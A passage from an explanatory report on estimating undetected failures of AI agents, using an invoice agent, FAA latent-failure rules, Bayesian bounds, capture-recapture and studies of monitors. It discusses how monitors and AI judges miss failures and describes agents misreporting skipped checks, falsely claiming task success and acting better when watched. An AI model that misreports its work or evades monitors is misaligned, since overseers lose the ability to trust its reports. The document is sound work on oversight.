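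The FAA illustrates the first condition with a Lauda Air crash caused by two failures in a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft on the runway. After the crash, the FAA required a third lock on the reverser, so that three things would have to fail instead of two.

### Why an average was not enough

Two pairs of failures from the FAA's guidance show what the extra limits do. Each pair consists of a latent failure and an active one:

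| | Check every 1,000 hours | Check every 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Latent failures per hour | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Probability of a latent failure just before a check | 4 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Active failures per hour | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Probability of both, per flight hour | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Limit exceeded | 1/1000 for latent failures | 10⁻⁵ for the remaining risk |

Each pair is well below 10⁻⁹. But with a check every 1,000 hours, one aircraft in 250 would be flying without its backup just before the check. Checking every 250 hours would reduce this to the permitted one in 1,000. In this calculation, the FAA multiplies the failure rate by the whole interval between checks, not by half of it, which is the average time a failure goes undetected.

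With a check every ten hours, the latent failure is rare and brief, but an aircraft that has it faces a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 20,000 times the average limit. More frequent checks would not change that figure. To lower it, the manufacturer would need a more reliable second part or another backup.

These limits can reject the design with the lower average risk. A pair with a latent probability of 1/1000 and an active failure rate of 10⁻⁶ would meet all of them, but its combined probability of 10⁻⁹ is five times that of the rejected pair with the ten-hour check. A manufacturer that fully trusted its figures should prefer the rejected pair.

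The accepted pair is safer if the estimate of the latent failure is badly wrong. If the latent failure were always present, the accepted pair would cause a catastrophe about once in a million flight hours, and the rejected pair about once in 50,000. The extra limits reduce average safety slightly but protect against this kind of mistake. That tradeoff seems reasonable, since the FAA acknowledges that data on component failures usually aren't precise enough for accurate estimates.

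The aviation industry objected to the first version of the rule, which applied the 1/1000 limit to every significant latent failure unless the manufacturer could show that this was impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, complained that the limit would cover even failures that were dangerous only in combination with three or four others. The FAA kept the limit as a requirement only for the two-failure case and moved the general version to its guidance as one acceptable way to comply. The guidance allows longer intervals between checks if meeting the limit would require complicated maintenance between flights, because a mistake during that work could create a new danger.

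### Assuming the hidden failure has happened

Garmin also asked for an exemption, which the FAA granted. A manufacturer doesn't have to eliminate a latent failure or shorten its duration if the system would still meet the average limits with that failure already present. The manufacturer sets the probability of the latent failure to 1 in the calculation, so it doesn't need to know how often the failure happens or how long it stays hidden. The European version of the rule has no such exemption.

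This is the most useful part of the rule for AI agents because it avoids the numbers that are hardest to estimate. If the invoice company assumes that its agent has stopped checking for fraud but still reports the checks as done, it can see that nothing else would currently prevent a large fraudulent payment.

Suppose the company has a clerk approve every payment above $100,000. A fraudulent invoice of that size arrives once in ten months on average, and the clerk catches nine out of ten. If the agent never checked for fraud, the company would pay such an invoice about once in 100 months, or once in ten months without the clerk. Neither figure depends on the company's guesses about how often the agent skips checks or gets caught. If the company's limit were one such loss in five years, the arrangement with the clerk would meet it.

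The clerk counts as a second barrier only if the clerk and the agent can fail independently. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A clerk who approves a payment because the agent reported that the invoice passed its fraud check would fail together with the agent, unlike one who phones the supplier on a number already on file.

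The warning system needs the same treatment. The FAA's guidance counts the loss of a warning as a separate failure condition. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the combination of that failure and a broken warning must be extremely improbable. The invoice company could likewise list "the fraud log stops recording" as a separate failure mode and ask who would notice.

Another advantage is that the company can start from the loss instead of from a list of the agent's possible errors. It may never think of every reason the agent might approve a fraudulent invoice, but it can assume that the agent has approved one, for whatever reason, and check whether something else would stop the payment. This helps with the problem in the two hospitals, where the teams left the most commonly reported failure off their worksheets.

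The test would be wasteful for minor failures such as misspelled payment references, which don't need a second barrier. The FAA likewise limits its rule to failures that could contribute to hazardous or catastrophic conditions. The test also doesn't rank the failures that don't pass it, so a company with several of them would still need something like the expected loss to decide which to fix first.

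### How agents differ from aircraft parts

For an agent, the 1/1000 limit is much harder to apply than the limit on remaining risk, because the invoice company has no service record like those for aircraft parts. Even if it built one, a new version of the AI model could make that record irrelevant.

The FAA intends its probability figures for "statistically controllable" hazards and does not consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors. For complex systems that engineers cannot test in every possible state, it relies on disciplined development to find and correct design mistakes. When an agent skips a fraud check, the failure is more like a crew error or a design mistake than a worn-out lock. The FAA's approach to such errors would therefore support independent barriers and careful development, but not a claim that the agent's failure probability is below 1/1000.

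Inspecting an agent also establishes less than inspecting a lock. A broken lock stays broken until someone repairs it, so a successful inspection establishes that the lock works at that moment. An agent may make the fraud check in the morning and skip it in the afternoon. A passed test is some evidence about how often it skips checks, but it doesn't restore the agent to a known working state. Unlike a lock, an agent may also behave better because an inspector is watching.

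The FAA's safety calculations also exclude sabotage and similar intentional acts. They do cover outside events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but these don't become more likely when an aircraft's backup has failed. A fraudster who discovers that the company has stopped checking invoices will send more fraudulent ones. If a large fraudulent invoice then arrived every week instead of every ten months, the same clerk would let one through about every ten weeks. The company should therefore test its remaining barriers against the number of attacks it would face after someone had found the gap.

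## Bayesian estimates of failures nobody saw

The invoice company can test its other barriers by assuming that the agent has already stopped checking for fraud, without knowing how often that happens. But it needs a frequency to compare skipped checks with its other failures, and so far it has only guessed that one happens each month. It can use its records to improve that guess, even if they contain no skipped checks, as long as it accounts for the share of skipped checks it would have noticed.

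If n is the number of invoices, r the true failure rate per invoice and d the probability of detecting a failure, the company should expect to catch about n × d × r failures. With 10,000 invoices a month, one skipped check per 10,000 invoices and a d of 0.05, it should expect 0.05 catches a month. Those 10,000 invoices provide only as much evidence about how often failures occur as 500 fully observed ones.

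### What an empty log rules out

Suppose the company catches no skipped checks in a month. To set an upper limit on the failure rate, statisticians find the highest rate at which an empty log would not be surprising, which usually means it had at least a 5% chance of happening.

Each invoice has a chance of d × r of producing a failure that someone catches. The chance that n invoices produce none is (1 − d × r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−n × d × r) when failures are rare. This falls to 5% when n × d × r is about 3, so

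upper bound on r = 3 / (n × d)

With perfect detection, this is the "rule of three", which limits the rate to three skipped checks per 10,000 invoices. The rule is a case of a bound that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. When d is 0.05, the limit is 60 per 10,000. Sixty skipped checks a month would cost the company about $2.9 million, compared with the $47,500 it estimates from its guess.

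The bound means that a rate above 60 per 10,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of leaving the log empty. It doesn't mean that a rate near 60 is likely, but it does show that the empty log is weak evidence that failures are rare. To lower the bound to one per 10,000, the company would need to process 600,000 invoices without catching a failure, which would take five years.

In some systems, no number of unflagged conversations would be enough to show that failures are rare. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated quality gate flagged none of the 100 test conversations in one batch. The uncorrected rule of three would put the share of defective conversations at 3% at most, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave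 no response or broke a fixed rule. The detection probability d was therefore zero for most defects, so the corrected bound for them, 3 / (n × d), has no finite value.

An AI judge in the same system wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but nobody had connected the notes to the gate. A failure that someone notices but doesn't record affects an estimate of frequency in the same way as a missed one.

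### Starting from a prior

The rule of three gives a limit, but a risk score usually needs a best estimate. Bayesian methods can provide one. They start with a prior, which describes how probable each possible failure rate seemed beforehand, and combine it with the evidence to produce a posterior.

The Gamma distribution is a convenient prior for a failure rate. Its two parameters can be read as the results of an imaginary earlier trial. The first, the shape, is the number of failures in that trial, and the second is the number of fully observed runs. With a shape of 0.5 and 1,000 runs, the prior mean is 0.5 / 1,000, or five failures per 10,000 runs. A shape of 0.5 puts most of the probability on low rates and leaves some for much higher ones, which suits a failure that is probably rare but might not be.

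To update this prior, the company adds the failures it caught to the shape and the effective number of runs, n × d, to the 1,000:

posterior mean = (0.5 + failures caught) / (1,000 + n × d)

The posterior mean is the average of all the possible rates, weighted by how probable each now is. These are the results for 10,000 invoices, with every rate given per 10,000:

| | Before any evidence | d = 1 | d = 0.05 |
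|---|---|---|---|
| Mean if the company catches none | 5 | 0.45 | 3.3 |
| Rate with a 95% chance of being higher than the true one, if it catches none | 19 | 1.7 | 13 |
| Mean if it catches one | 5 | 1.4 | 10 |

With perfect detection, a month with no detected failures cuts the estimate to an eleventh of its starting value. When d is 0.05, such a month cuts the estimate by only a third, because it adds the equivalent of 500 runs to the 1,000 the company imagined. Detecting a single failure at that d would double the estimate to ten.

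Replacing the guess of one skipped check a month with the posterior mean of 3.3 raises the expected uncaught loss from $47,500 to about $158,000.

### Catches that are false alarms

These calculations assume that every catch is a real failure. If the company counts unconfirmed warnings instead, it has to remove the false alarms first. The standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges, is

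r = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (d − false alarm rate)

Of the 9,899 invoices that the agent either handled correctly or paid in the wrong amount, the monitor flags about 111, or 1.12%. With a false alarm rate of 1% and a d of 0.6, the formula gives about 20 wrong amounts, which is right. But if the company believed that the false alarm rate was 1.1%, it would estimate about four, and at 0.9% it would estimate about 37.

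*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes the same sensitivity on online platforms. When violations are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate matters much more than an error in the share of violations the labeller catches, and measuring a small false alarm rate takes many confirmed negatives. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within their permitted limits, treats its corrected violation rates only as a sensitivity analysis for this kind of judge error. The invoice company can avoid this problem more easily because staff can check 111 warnings a month, which leaves 12 confirmed errors.

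### Why more data does not reveal d

Those 12 confirmed errors are equally consistent with 20 wrong amounts and a d of 0.6 or 120 wrong amounts and a d of 0.1. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and it arises because the records depend only on the product of r and d. Another year of records would make the monthly average of catches more precise but wouldn't help the company choose between the two explanations.

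Some comparisons remain valid even when failures go undetected. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) relies on an AI judge that raised very few false alarms but missed a substantial number of cases. The paper therefore treats its overall rate of 10.91% as "at least 10.91%". It still treats the approximate ratios between groups of models as reliable, on the assumption that the judge missed the same share of cases in each group. Similarly, the invoice company could tell whether wrong amounts had doubled since last year if its monitor hadn't changed. It couldn't compare wrong amounts with skipped checks this way, because their detection probabilities are very different.

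A company that is unsure of d can give it a prior too. Suppose it thinks a connected monitor catches everything, but there is a 10% chance that nobody connected it, as with the coffee brand's gate, which would make d zero. It uses the same Gamma prior for the failure rate, and the monitor catches nothing in 10,000 invoices. A disconnected monitor was certain to catch nothing, while a working one had about a 30% chance of catching nothing, averaged over the Gamma prior. This raises the probability of a disconnected monitor from 10% to about 27%.

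If the monitor is disconnected, the company has learned nothing and the estimate is still five per 10,000. If it works, the estimate is 0.45 per 10,000. Weighting these estimates by 27% and 73% respectively gives about 1.7 per 10,000. Using the company's average d of 0.9 instead would give 0.5 per 10,000, less than a third of that.

If the monitor keeps catching nothing, the estimated failure rate eventually rises again. After a million invoices without a catch, the probability that the monitor is disconnected would be about 78%, and the estimated failure rate would be back up to 3.9 per 10,000. A single genuine catch would rule out a disconnected monitor.

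Often a team can at least put limits on d. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such limits into estimates of how often AI models fail. This made the estimates less variable, especially when human labels were scarce, but introduced a small bias. The team still has to get the limits from something other than the count of catches.

### Planted faults

The most direct way to measure d is to plant faults and see how many the monitor catches. The company can't easily make its agent skip a fraud check on demand, so it can instead take copies of normal records, delete the call to the fraud service, leave the agent's report of a completed check in place, and pass the copies to whoever normally looks for problems. This tests every step of detection, including whether a warning reaches the log.

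If the company planted 40 skipped checks and caught two, its estimate of d would be 0.05. With so few catches, the 95% range for d runs from about 0.006 to 0.17, and the bound on skipped checks could be from 18 to about 490 per 10,000 invoices. Planting 400 and catching 20 would narrow the range for d to roughly 0.03 to 0.08. The rule of three can also put an upper limit on d. Zhang and colleagues use it to show that a gate that caught none of 23 confirmed defects probably has a d of at most 13%.

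Related faults provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If the company plants ten skipped checks in one supplier's records, it mostly learns whether people notice problems with that supplier. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports in its full title that correcting for clustering "killed" its planted-defect result.

Planted faults also have to resemble real ones. People tend to plant the failures they can imagine, which are probably easier to find. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, avoided invented faults by taking old versions of 20 software projects and collecting 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. They then asked AI agents to look for bugs in the old versions. The best configuration found 20.8% of those 2,457 bugs.

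That figure is the probability of detecting a real bug, but only among bugs that people eventually found. It can't show how well the agents, or anyone else, would find the rest. The agents also reported thousands of other bugs, and a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of a sample as real, so even a long maintenance record was far from complete.

### Two detectors

A company can estimate d without planting anything if it has two independent ways of finding failures. Suppose the monitor finds 30 wrong amounts over some period, an auditor who doesn't know the monitor's results finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The monitor caught half of the auditor's 20, which suggests its d is 0.5. If the 30 it found are half of all wrong amounts, there were 60. The two lists contain 40 different errors, so about 20 remain unseen.

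The general formula is

estimated total = (first count × second count) / number in common

Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to estimate animal populations by marking one catch and looking for the marks in the next. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces it to Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) discusses the mathematician George Pólya's version, in which two proofreaders read the same text and the overlap between their lists of errors gives an estimate of how many errors both missed.

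Chapman's 1951 correction reduces the bias when counts are small. It adds one to each number before dividing and subtracts one at the end, which gives about 58 in the example instead of 60. It also gives an estimate when the lists have nothing in common, but that estimate can be uninformative. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted work in which one reviewer found no defects and the other found 12, and estimates a total of 12. When one reviewer finds nothing, the correction always returns the other's count, because a reviewer who finds nothing provides no information about how much the other missed.

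### Shared blind spots

The calculation depends on the two detectors missing failures independently. Suppose there were 100 wrong amounts, and 40 of them involved credit notes that neither the monitor nor the auditor opens. The monitor could find 30 of the others and the auditor 20, with ten in common, and the estimate would still be 60. The company would think it had missed 20 errors when it had missed 60.

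Milder dependence also lowers the estimate. If both detectors are better at noticing large errors, they will agree more often. With 15 errors in common instead of ten, the estimated total would fall to 40, and only five errors would seem to have been missed by both. Dependence can instead raise the estimate if each detector specialises in what the other misses, but too much agreement is more likely when two people or programs look at the same records.

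Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 of the coffee agent's conversations. One flagged 15 and the other nine, with eight in common, for a total of 16. The formula estimates that about 17 were defective, only about one more than they flagged. However, both people worked from the same transcripts and the same written guide, so both would have missed a defect that left no trace in the transcript.

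*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used two automated searches, which flagged 49 and 56 relevant markets, 30 of them in common. From that overlap, it estimated a total of about 91, with a 95% interval of 78 to 104. The interval accounts only for chance. The paper notes that the searches probably also depend on each other in a way that makes the total too low, and it treats the estimate as a diagnostic rather than a count.

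For AI monitors, the dependence can be very strong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one such case would be expected from independent errors. Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

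Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.39 provide as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

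Two runs of one model are an even worse choice. Paina and colleagues found that, within the same type of bug, runs of one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. A team that used two of these runs for capture-recapture would see a large overlap and conclude that few bugs remained. The invoice company would do better to pair its monitor with a source of different information, such as the suppliers' own statements of what they received.

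### Fraud and safety violations that nobody caught

Economists have estimated undetected violations by comparing settings that received different levels of scrutiny. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the 2001 Enron scandal, its former clients had to hire new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny from investors and journalists. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses this change to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected.

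They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other large companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of the clients' existing fraud. The normal detection probability is then the share of other companies caught in that period, divided by the share of former Andersen clients caught. It ranged from 0.29 to 0.52 across four measures of misconduct, and their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 0.45. They divided the observed rate of securities fraud by the detection probability and concluded that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

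The first assumption has some support. In accounting data from before the collapse, Andersen's clients looked no more fraudulent than other companies, and once the scrutiny had faded, they were no more likely to be caught. The second assumption is harder to believe, but if the new auditors also missed some fraud, the normal detection probability is below 0.33 and fraud is even more common. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since the companies settled the cases out of court.

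The invoice company can run its own version of this experiment by choosing invoices at random for a thorough review. Random choice satisfies the first assumption. If the reviewers found two wrong amounts per 1,000 invoices and the usual monitor caught 1.2 per 1,000, d would be 0.6. The company would need to pool many months of reviews, because a ratio based on two or three errors could easily be wrong by half.

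Inspectors can also differ in how many violations they miss. Feinstein's *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) used data from more than 1,000 Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections to model how often violations occurred, allowing for inspectors missing some of them and for violations lasting from one inspection to the next. It also examined how detection rates varied among inspectors and how undetected violations related to abnormal events at the plants. If two inspectors visit similar plants and one reports half as many violations, the difference is probably due to the inspectors. But the comparison doesn't show how many violations the better inspector misses, so estimating the total requires a further assumption.

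### Kinds of failure nobody has listed

All of these methods estimate the rate of a failure that the company has already thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses the chance that an agent's next run will contain a kind of failure that no tester has seen.

Good's classic 1953 estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If reviewers read 1,000 invoices and three kinds of error turned up exactly once, the chance that the next invoice contains a new kind is about 0.3%. Many one-off finds suggest that more kinds remain unseen. In simulations with 20 equally common bugs, *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) found that the average estimate never fell below the true chance.

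Developers usually check such numbers repeatedly and stop testing when the numbers look good enough. This makes an ordinary 95% bound too optimistic, because each check is another opportunity for a lucky result. Li and colleagues constructed a bound that remains valid however often a developer checks it. They tried it on records of real coding-agent sessions, in which they had distinguished 538 kinds of failure. Even with perfect labels, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show only that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

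Labels from an AI judge are cheaper, but the judge can miss failures. Li and colleagues therefore require that every true failure have some chance of being checked against the correct answer, even if the judge finds no failure. Otherwise, a kind of failure that the judge always misses could stay off the list however many sessions it labelled. When they checked only a random share of sessions, they needed 896 correct labels instead of 3,045, but the agent had to complete 8,943 sessions. For the invoice company, this means people should review some of the payments that passed every check, not only the ones with warnings.

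### Counting detectability once

With a corrected frequency, it is legitimate to use detection twice in calculating the expected uncaught loss, once to estimate how many failures happened and once to work out how many of them did harm.

The probability of ever discovering a failure can differ from the probability of stopping it in time. Suppose the monitor stops 12 of the 20 wrong amounts and a month-end audit finds four of the other eight. The company has then discovered 16 of 20, so it should divide its count by 0.8 to get the frequency. But it stopped only 60% in time, so the uncaught share is 0.4 and the loss, at $1,000 per error, is $8,000. Using 0.8 for both steps would give $4,000, and using 0.6 for both would give about $10,700.

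After these two steps, the risk score needs no third penalty for poor detection. For the skipped fraud checks, the estimate of 3.3 per 10,000 is already seven times what it would be with perfect detection, because the posterior mean includes the high rates that the company couldn't rule out, weighted by their probability. Doubling the loss of $158,000 because the failure is "hard to detect", or multiplying it by a D of 10, would count the same uncertainty twice. Using the upper bound of 60 in place of the mean and calling the result an expected loss would be a similar mistake.

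A small company may still give a rare, large loss more weight than its expected value. That is a reason for caution about all large losses, including those from failures that set off an alarm, so it belongs in a general policy and not in the detection term.

When d is uncertain, the company should keep the steps separate but work out the loss for each possible d and average only at the end. In the example of the monitor that might be disconnected, all the uncaught failures occur in the case where it is. A 27% chance of five uncaught failures per 10,000 gives an average of about 1.3 per 10,000. Multiplying the average failure rate of 1.7 by the average uncaught share of 27% gives about 0.45, only a third as many.

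### If the prior drives the answer

A sceptic could object that the estimate of 3.3 comes mostly from the prior, which somebody made up. At a d of 0.05 this is true. The imagined trial contained 1,000 runs, and the real evidence is worth 500. Different priors, all with a shape of 0.5, give very different answers after 10,000 invoices without a catch:

| Prior mean per 10,000 | Prior runs | Posterior mean at d = 0.05 | Posterior mean at d = 1 |
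|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 8.3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The highest estimate is about 17 times the lowest when detection is poor, but only twice the lowest when detection is perfect, even though the priors differ by a factor of 100.

Avoiding Bayesian methods wouldn't make the evidence stronger. The company's occurrence rating of 2 for skipped checks is also a prior, but one that nobody has written down or updated. The rule of three needs no prior, but its bound of 60 is too loose to rank anything.

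Kaur reports the strength of the evidence separately, so that readers can apply it to their own prior odds. Suppose managers disagree about whether the agent skips one or ten of every 10,000 checks. If d is 0.05, a month without a catch has a 95% chance at the lower rate and a 61% chance at the higher one, so the empty log is 0.64 times as likely if the higher rate is true. A manager who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a 39% probability. One who gave it 90% should still give it 85%. Both can accept the 0.64 and see from it that the log is too weak as evidence to resolve their disagreement.

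Tests that imitate real use may provide more defensible priors than guesses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between rates of misbehaviour in simulated use and rates measured after release. But the correlation would be just as high if the detector had missed nine tenths of the misbehaviour in both settings. The company would therefore have to correct the simulated rate for d as well.

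### Better detection or more runs

Because the upper bound depends on n × d, doubling the detection rate lowers it as much as doubling the number of runs. If reviewers examined 1,000 invoices thoroughly enough to catch 90% of skipped checks and found none, the bound would be 3 / 900, or 0.33%, compared with 0.6% for the 10,000 invoices under the present monitoring. A clean review of about 560 invoices would be enough to match the 0.6%. If the company used both methods on different invoices, it could add the effective runs, and the bound would be 3 / 1,400, or 0.21%.

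Thorough reviews also make the prior matter less. They reduce the uncertainty about d too, since it is easier to verify with planted faults that a method catches about 90% of them than to tell a 5% catch rate from a 1% rate. A more thorough review doesn't always require more expensive people or models. When Paina and colleagues asked AI agents to audit a whole software project at once, the agents found fewer than 1% of the known bugs. Dividing the project into small sets of files raised that share roughly tenfold.

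Kaur reaches a similar conclusion about tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour in AI models. A very rare harm may be undetectable with any practical number of ordinary test prompts, and a more sensitive procedure is then the efficient way to learn about it. In one of Kaur's examples, a procedure provokes harm in 90% of attempts if the model is dangerous and in 10% if it is acceptable. One failed attempt is then as informative as about 4,400 clean results from a benchmark that has to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. A procedure that provoked harm in 90% of attempts with both kinds of model would be useless for telling them apart.

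For the invoice agent, the easiest improvement may be to review the fraud log. If the company did this for every payment and caught 90% of skipped checks, one month without finding one would lower the bound to 3.3 per 10,000. The bound would reach one per 10,000 in a little over three months, instead of five years.

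## Silent failures in deployed agents

The invoice example assumes that the company catches 60% of wrong amounts, which are silent failures. Researchers have measured how often agents and monitors catch comparable failures, and their results show which of the example's invented figures a company could replace with real measurements.

### Faults planted in tool results

Obada Kraishan's October 2026 experiment, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six AI models 24 multi-step tasks in simulated software, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. In most trials, a program interfered with one of the agent's tool calls. In some of these trials, the agent got an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool. In others, the call succeeded but the program altered the result, for instance by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. The remaining trials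 had no planted fault.

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694. In the others, the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88–94% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 46–71% |
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 18–37% |

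The last row leaves out fault-free trials in which the software produced an error of its own. Agents acknowledged 90% of those errors, as they should.

Agents detected 91% to 92% of each kind of explicit error, although the different kinds called for different responses. This suggests that the agents were reacting to the error message itself. An altered value comes without a message, so an agent has to check it against something else, such as a fuel level against the size of the tank.

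The obvious remedies didn't help. Kraishan told one pair of models to check after every tool call whether the result matched their expectations. They detected 59.6% of the wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reported 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their next action more often but were no more likely to reach the same outcome as a fault-free run. This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because there were only three pairs of models and only one showed a clear difference.

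The experiment has other limits. The tools were simulated. The agents themselves did the noticing, so the percentages don't show what an outside monitor would catch. An AI model judged from each agent's writing whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. On 92 trials, the model agreed with a human reader 86% of the time, a kappa of 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

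### What the agents recognised

Since the agents flagged 26.8% of correct results, they would presumably have flagged some of the altered ones for reasons unrelated to the alteration. Suppose these stray flags are independent noise, and let x be the share of altered results that the agents really recognised. Then

0.588 = x + (1 − x) × 0.268

and x is about 0.44. The estimate is rough. With both measured rates at the unfavourable ends of their ranges, x would be about 0.14, and at the favourable ends about 0.65, though both rates are unlikely to be that far off at once.

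The right figure depends on the company's purpose. If staff hold every flagged payment, they also hold the wrong payments that the agent flagged by luck, so the detection probability d is 0.588. It would be closer to 0.44 if the company could eliminate the stray flags.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the invoice company relied on the agent's own flags, and 20 of its 10,000 monthly invoices had a wrong amount. The agent would flag about 12 of those 20, along with about 2,675 (26.8%) of the other 9,980. Only 0.4% of the flagged invoices, or one in 228, would have a wrong amount.

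At $20 of staff time per flag, false alarms would cost about $53,500 a month, while correct flags would prevent about $11,800 of harm. The company would lose less by ignoring every flag and accepting the $20,000 of harm. A score that credits the agent for detecting 58.8% of errors should therefore include the cost of the false alarms.

The 26.8% false alarm rate is also for a single tool result. If the agent made three calls per invoice and false alarms were independent, it would flag about 61% of correct invoices. But the experiment counted any remark that treated a result as a problem, and a real alarm would probably have a stricter threshold. That would reduce false alarms but also catch fewer real errors.

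### Outside monitors

Outside monitors also raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a detector for customer-service agents that compares a model's internal activity at each step with its activity in successful runs. With a false alarm rate of 10%, a quarter of the detector's flags marked real failures when 5% of runs failed, but only 6% did when 1% of runs failed. If the detector worked equally well on the invoice agent, where 0.2% of runs fail, only about one flag in 80 would mark a real failure. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

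The detector also did worse on failures in which no tool had returned an error. Given one failed run and one successful one, it rated the failed run as more suspicious 79% of the time overall, but 62% of the time for these failures. Guessing would score 50%.

Companies often ask another AI model to judge whether an agent succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five such judges on customer-service runs in which the agent claimed to have finished a task but the database showed otherwise. On a test that paired one failed run with one successful run, no judge scored above 65%, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. A transcript can't always show whether a false claim of success is a mistake or a deliberate misreport, so some of these cases may be deceptive failures.

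A simple classifier that Advani trained on word patterns did much better. When each method flagged 10% of the runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false claims and the best judge caught 13%. About 7% of the runs in the study contained a false claim, and half of the classifier's flags were correct. At the invoice agent's lower failure rate, fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct.

A monitor can also flag problems constantly without detecting the errors that matter. In the auditing agent that Boston and colleagues monitored, structural defects hid the planted errors. The agent read every document as an invoice, so one monitor produced about 46 findings in every run, with or without a planted error.

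In such a system, d equals the false alarm rate. The usual formula for correcting a failure count divides by the difference between the two, which is zero, so no amount of monitoring data would be enough to estimate how often the planted errors occur. Boston and colleagues conclude that developers should first use monitors to find structural defects like this one, and expect to detect individual errors only after fixing those defects. They have tested only the early stage of this plan. Even their short list of 243 critical findings needed cleaning up, because 220 came from hidden files the test software had counted by mistake.

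### Warnings that do not stop the failure

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) studied errors that begin in the services an agent uses. They sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases, and 11 failed silently on at least one request. Many ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole database, which in one case was 691 times too large.

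They then built test services with similar faults and asked agents to count records. Without a safeguard, seven models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of faulty runs. They also gave an AI judge the results of a consistency check. The judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and warned the agent, but the agents still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of flagged runs. The share of faulty runs with a wrong count fell only to 71.2%.

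A company that used the judge's flag rate as its detection probability, d, would set d at about 0.82. But the warnings prevented only about 4% of the wrong answers, so d was close to 0.04 for calculating losses.

Wrong answers fell to 1.7% when the software that runs the tool calls withheld any count that failed a check that the number of records meeting a condition plus the number not meeting it equals the total. Performance on fault-free tasks stayed at 84.9%, but in faulty runs the agents mostly answered that they couldn't determine the count. Three newer models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of faulty runs without this safeguard and in at most 1.4% with it.

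The invoice company could likewise have its payment software add up an invoice's line items and tax, and hold the payment if the sum differs from the amount the agent entered. This would catch a misread total, but not a misread quantity if the agent had also misread the total to match. Dip and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested their method on six kinds of fault that they wrote after finishing it. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, so d was about 0.6 instead of 0.98.

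### Incidents and how long they last

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping categories. It puts 152 in "failure goes undetected", meaning nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people. In 114 of these, a person took part in each step of the work, so human involvement alone doesn't prevent silent failures.

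An agent made by Lovable, whose product builds apps from written instructions, reversed the logic of a login check, so the check blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. Nothing in the process of building and publishing the apps caught the mistake. More than 170 apps were published with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

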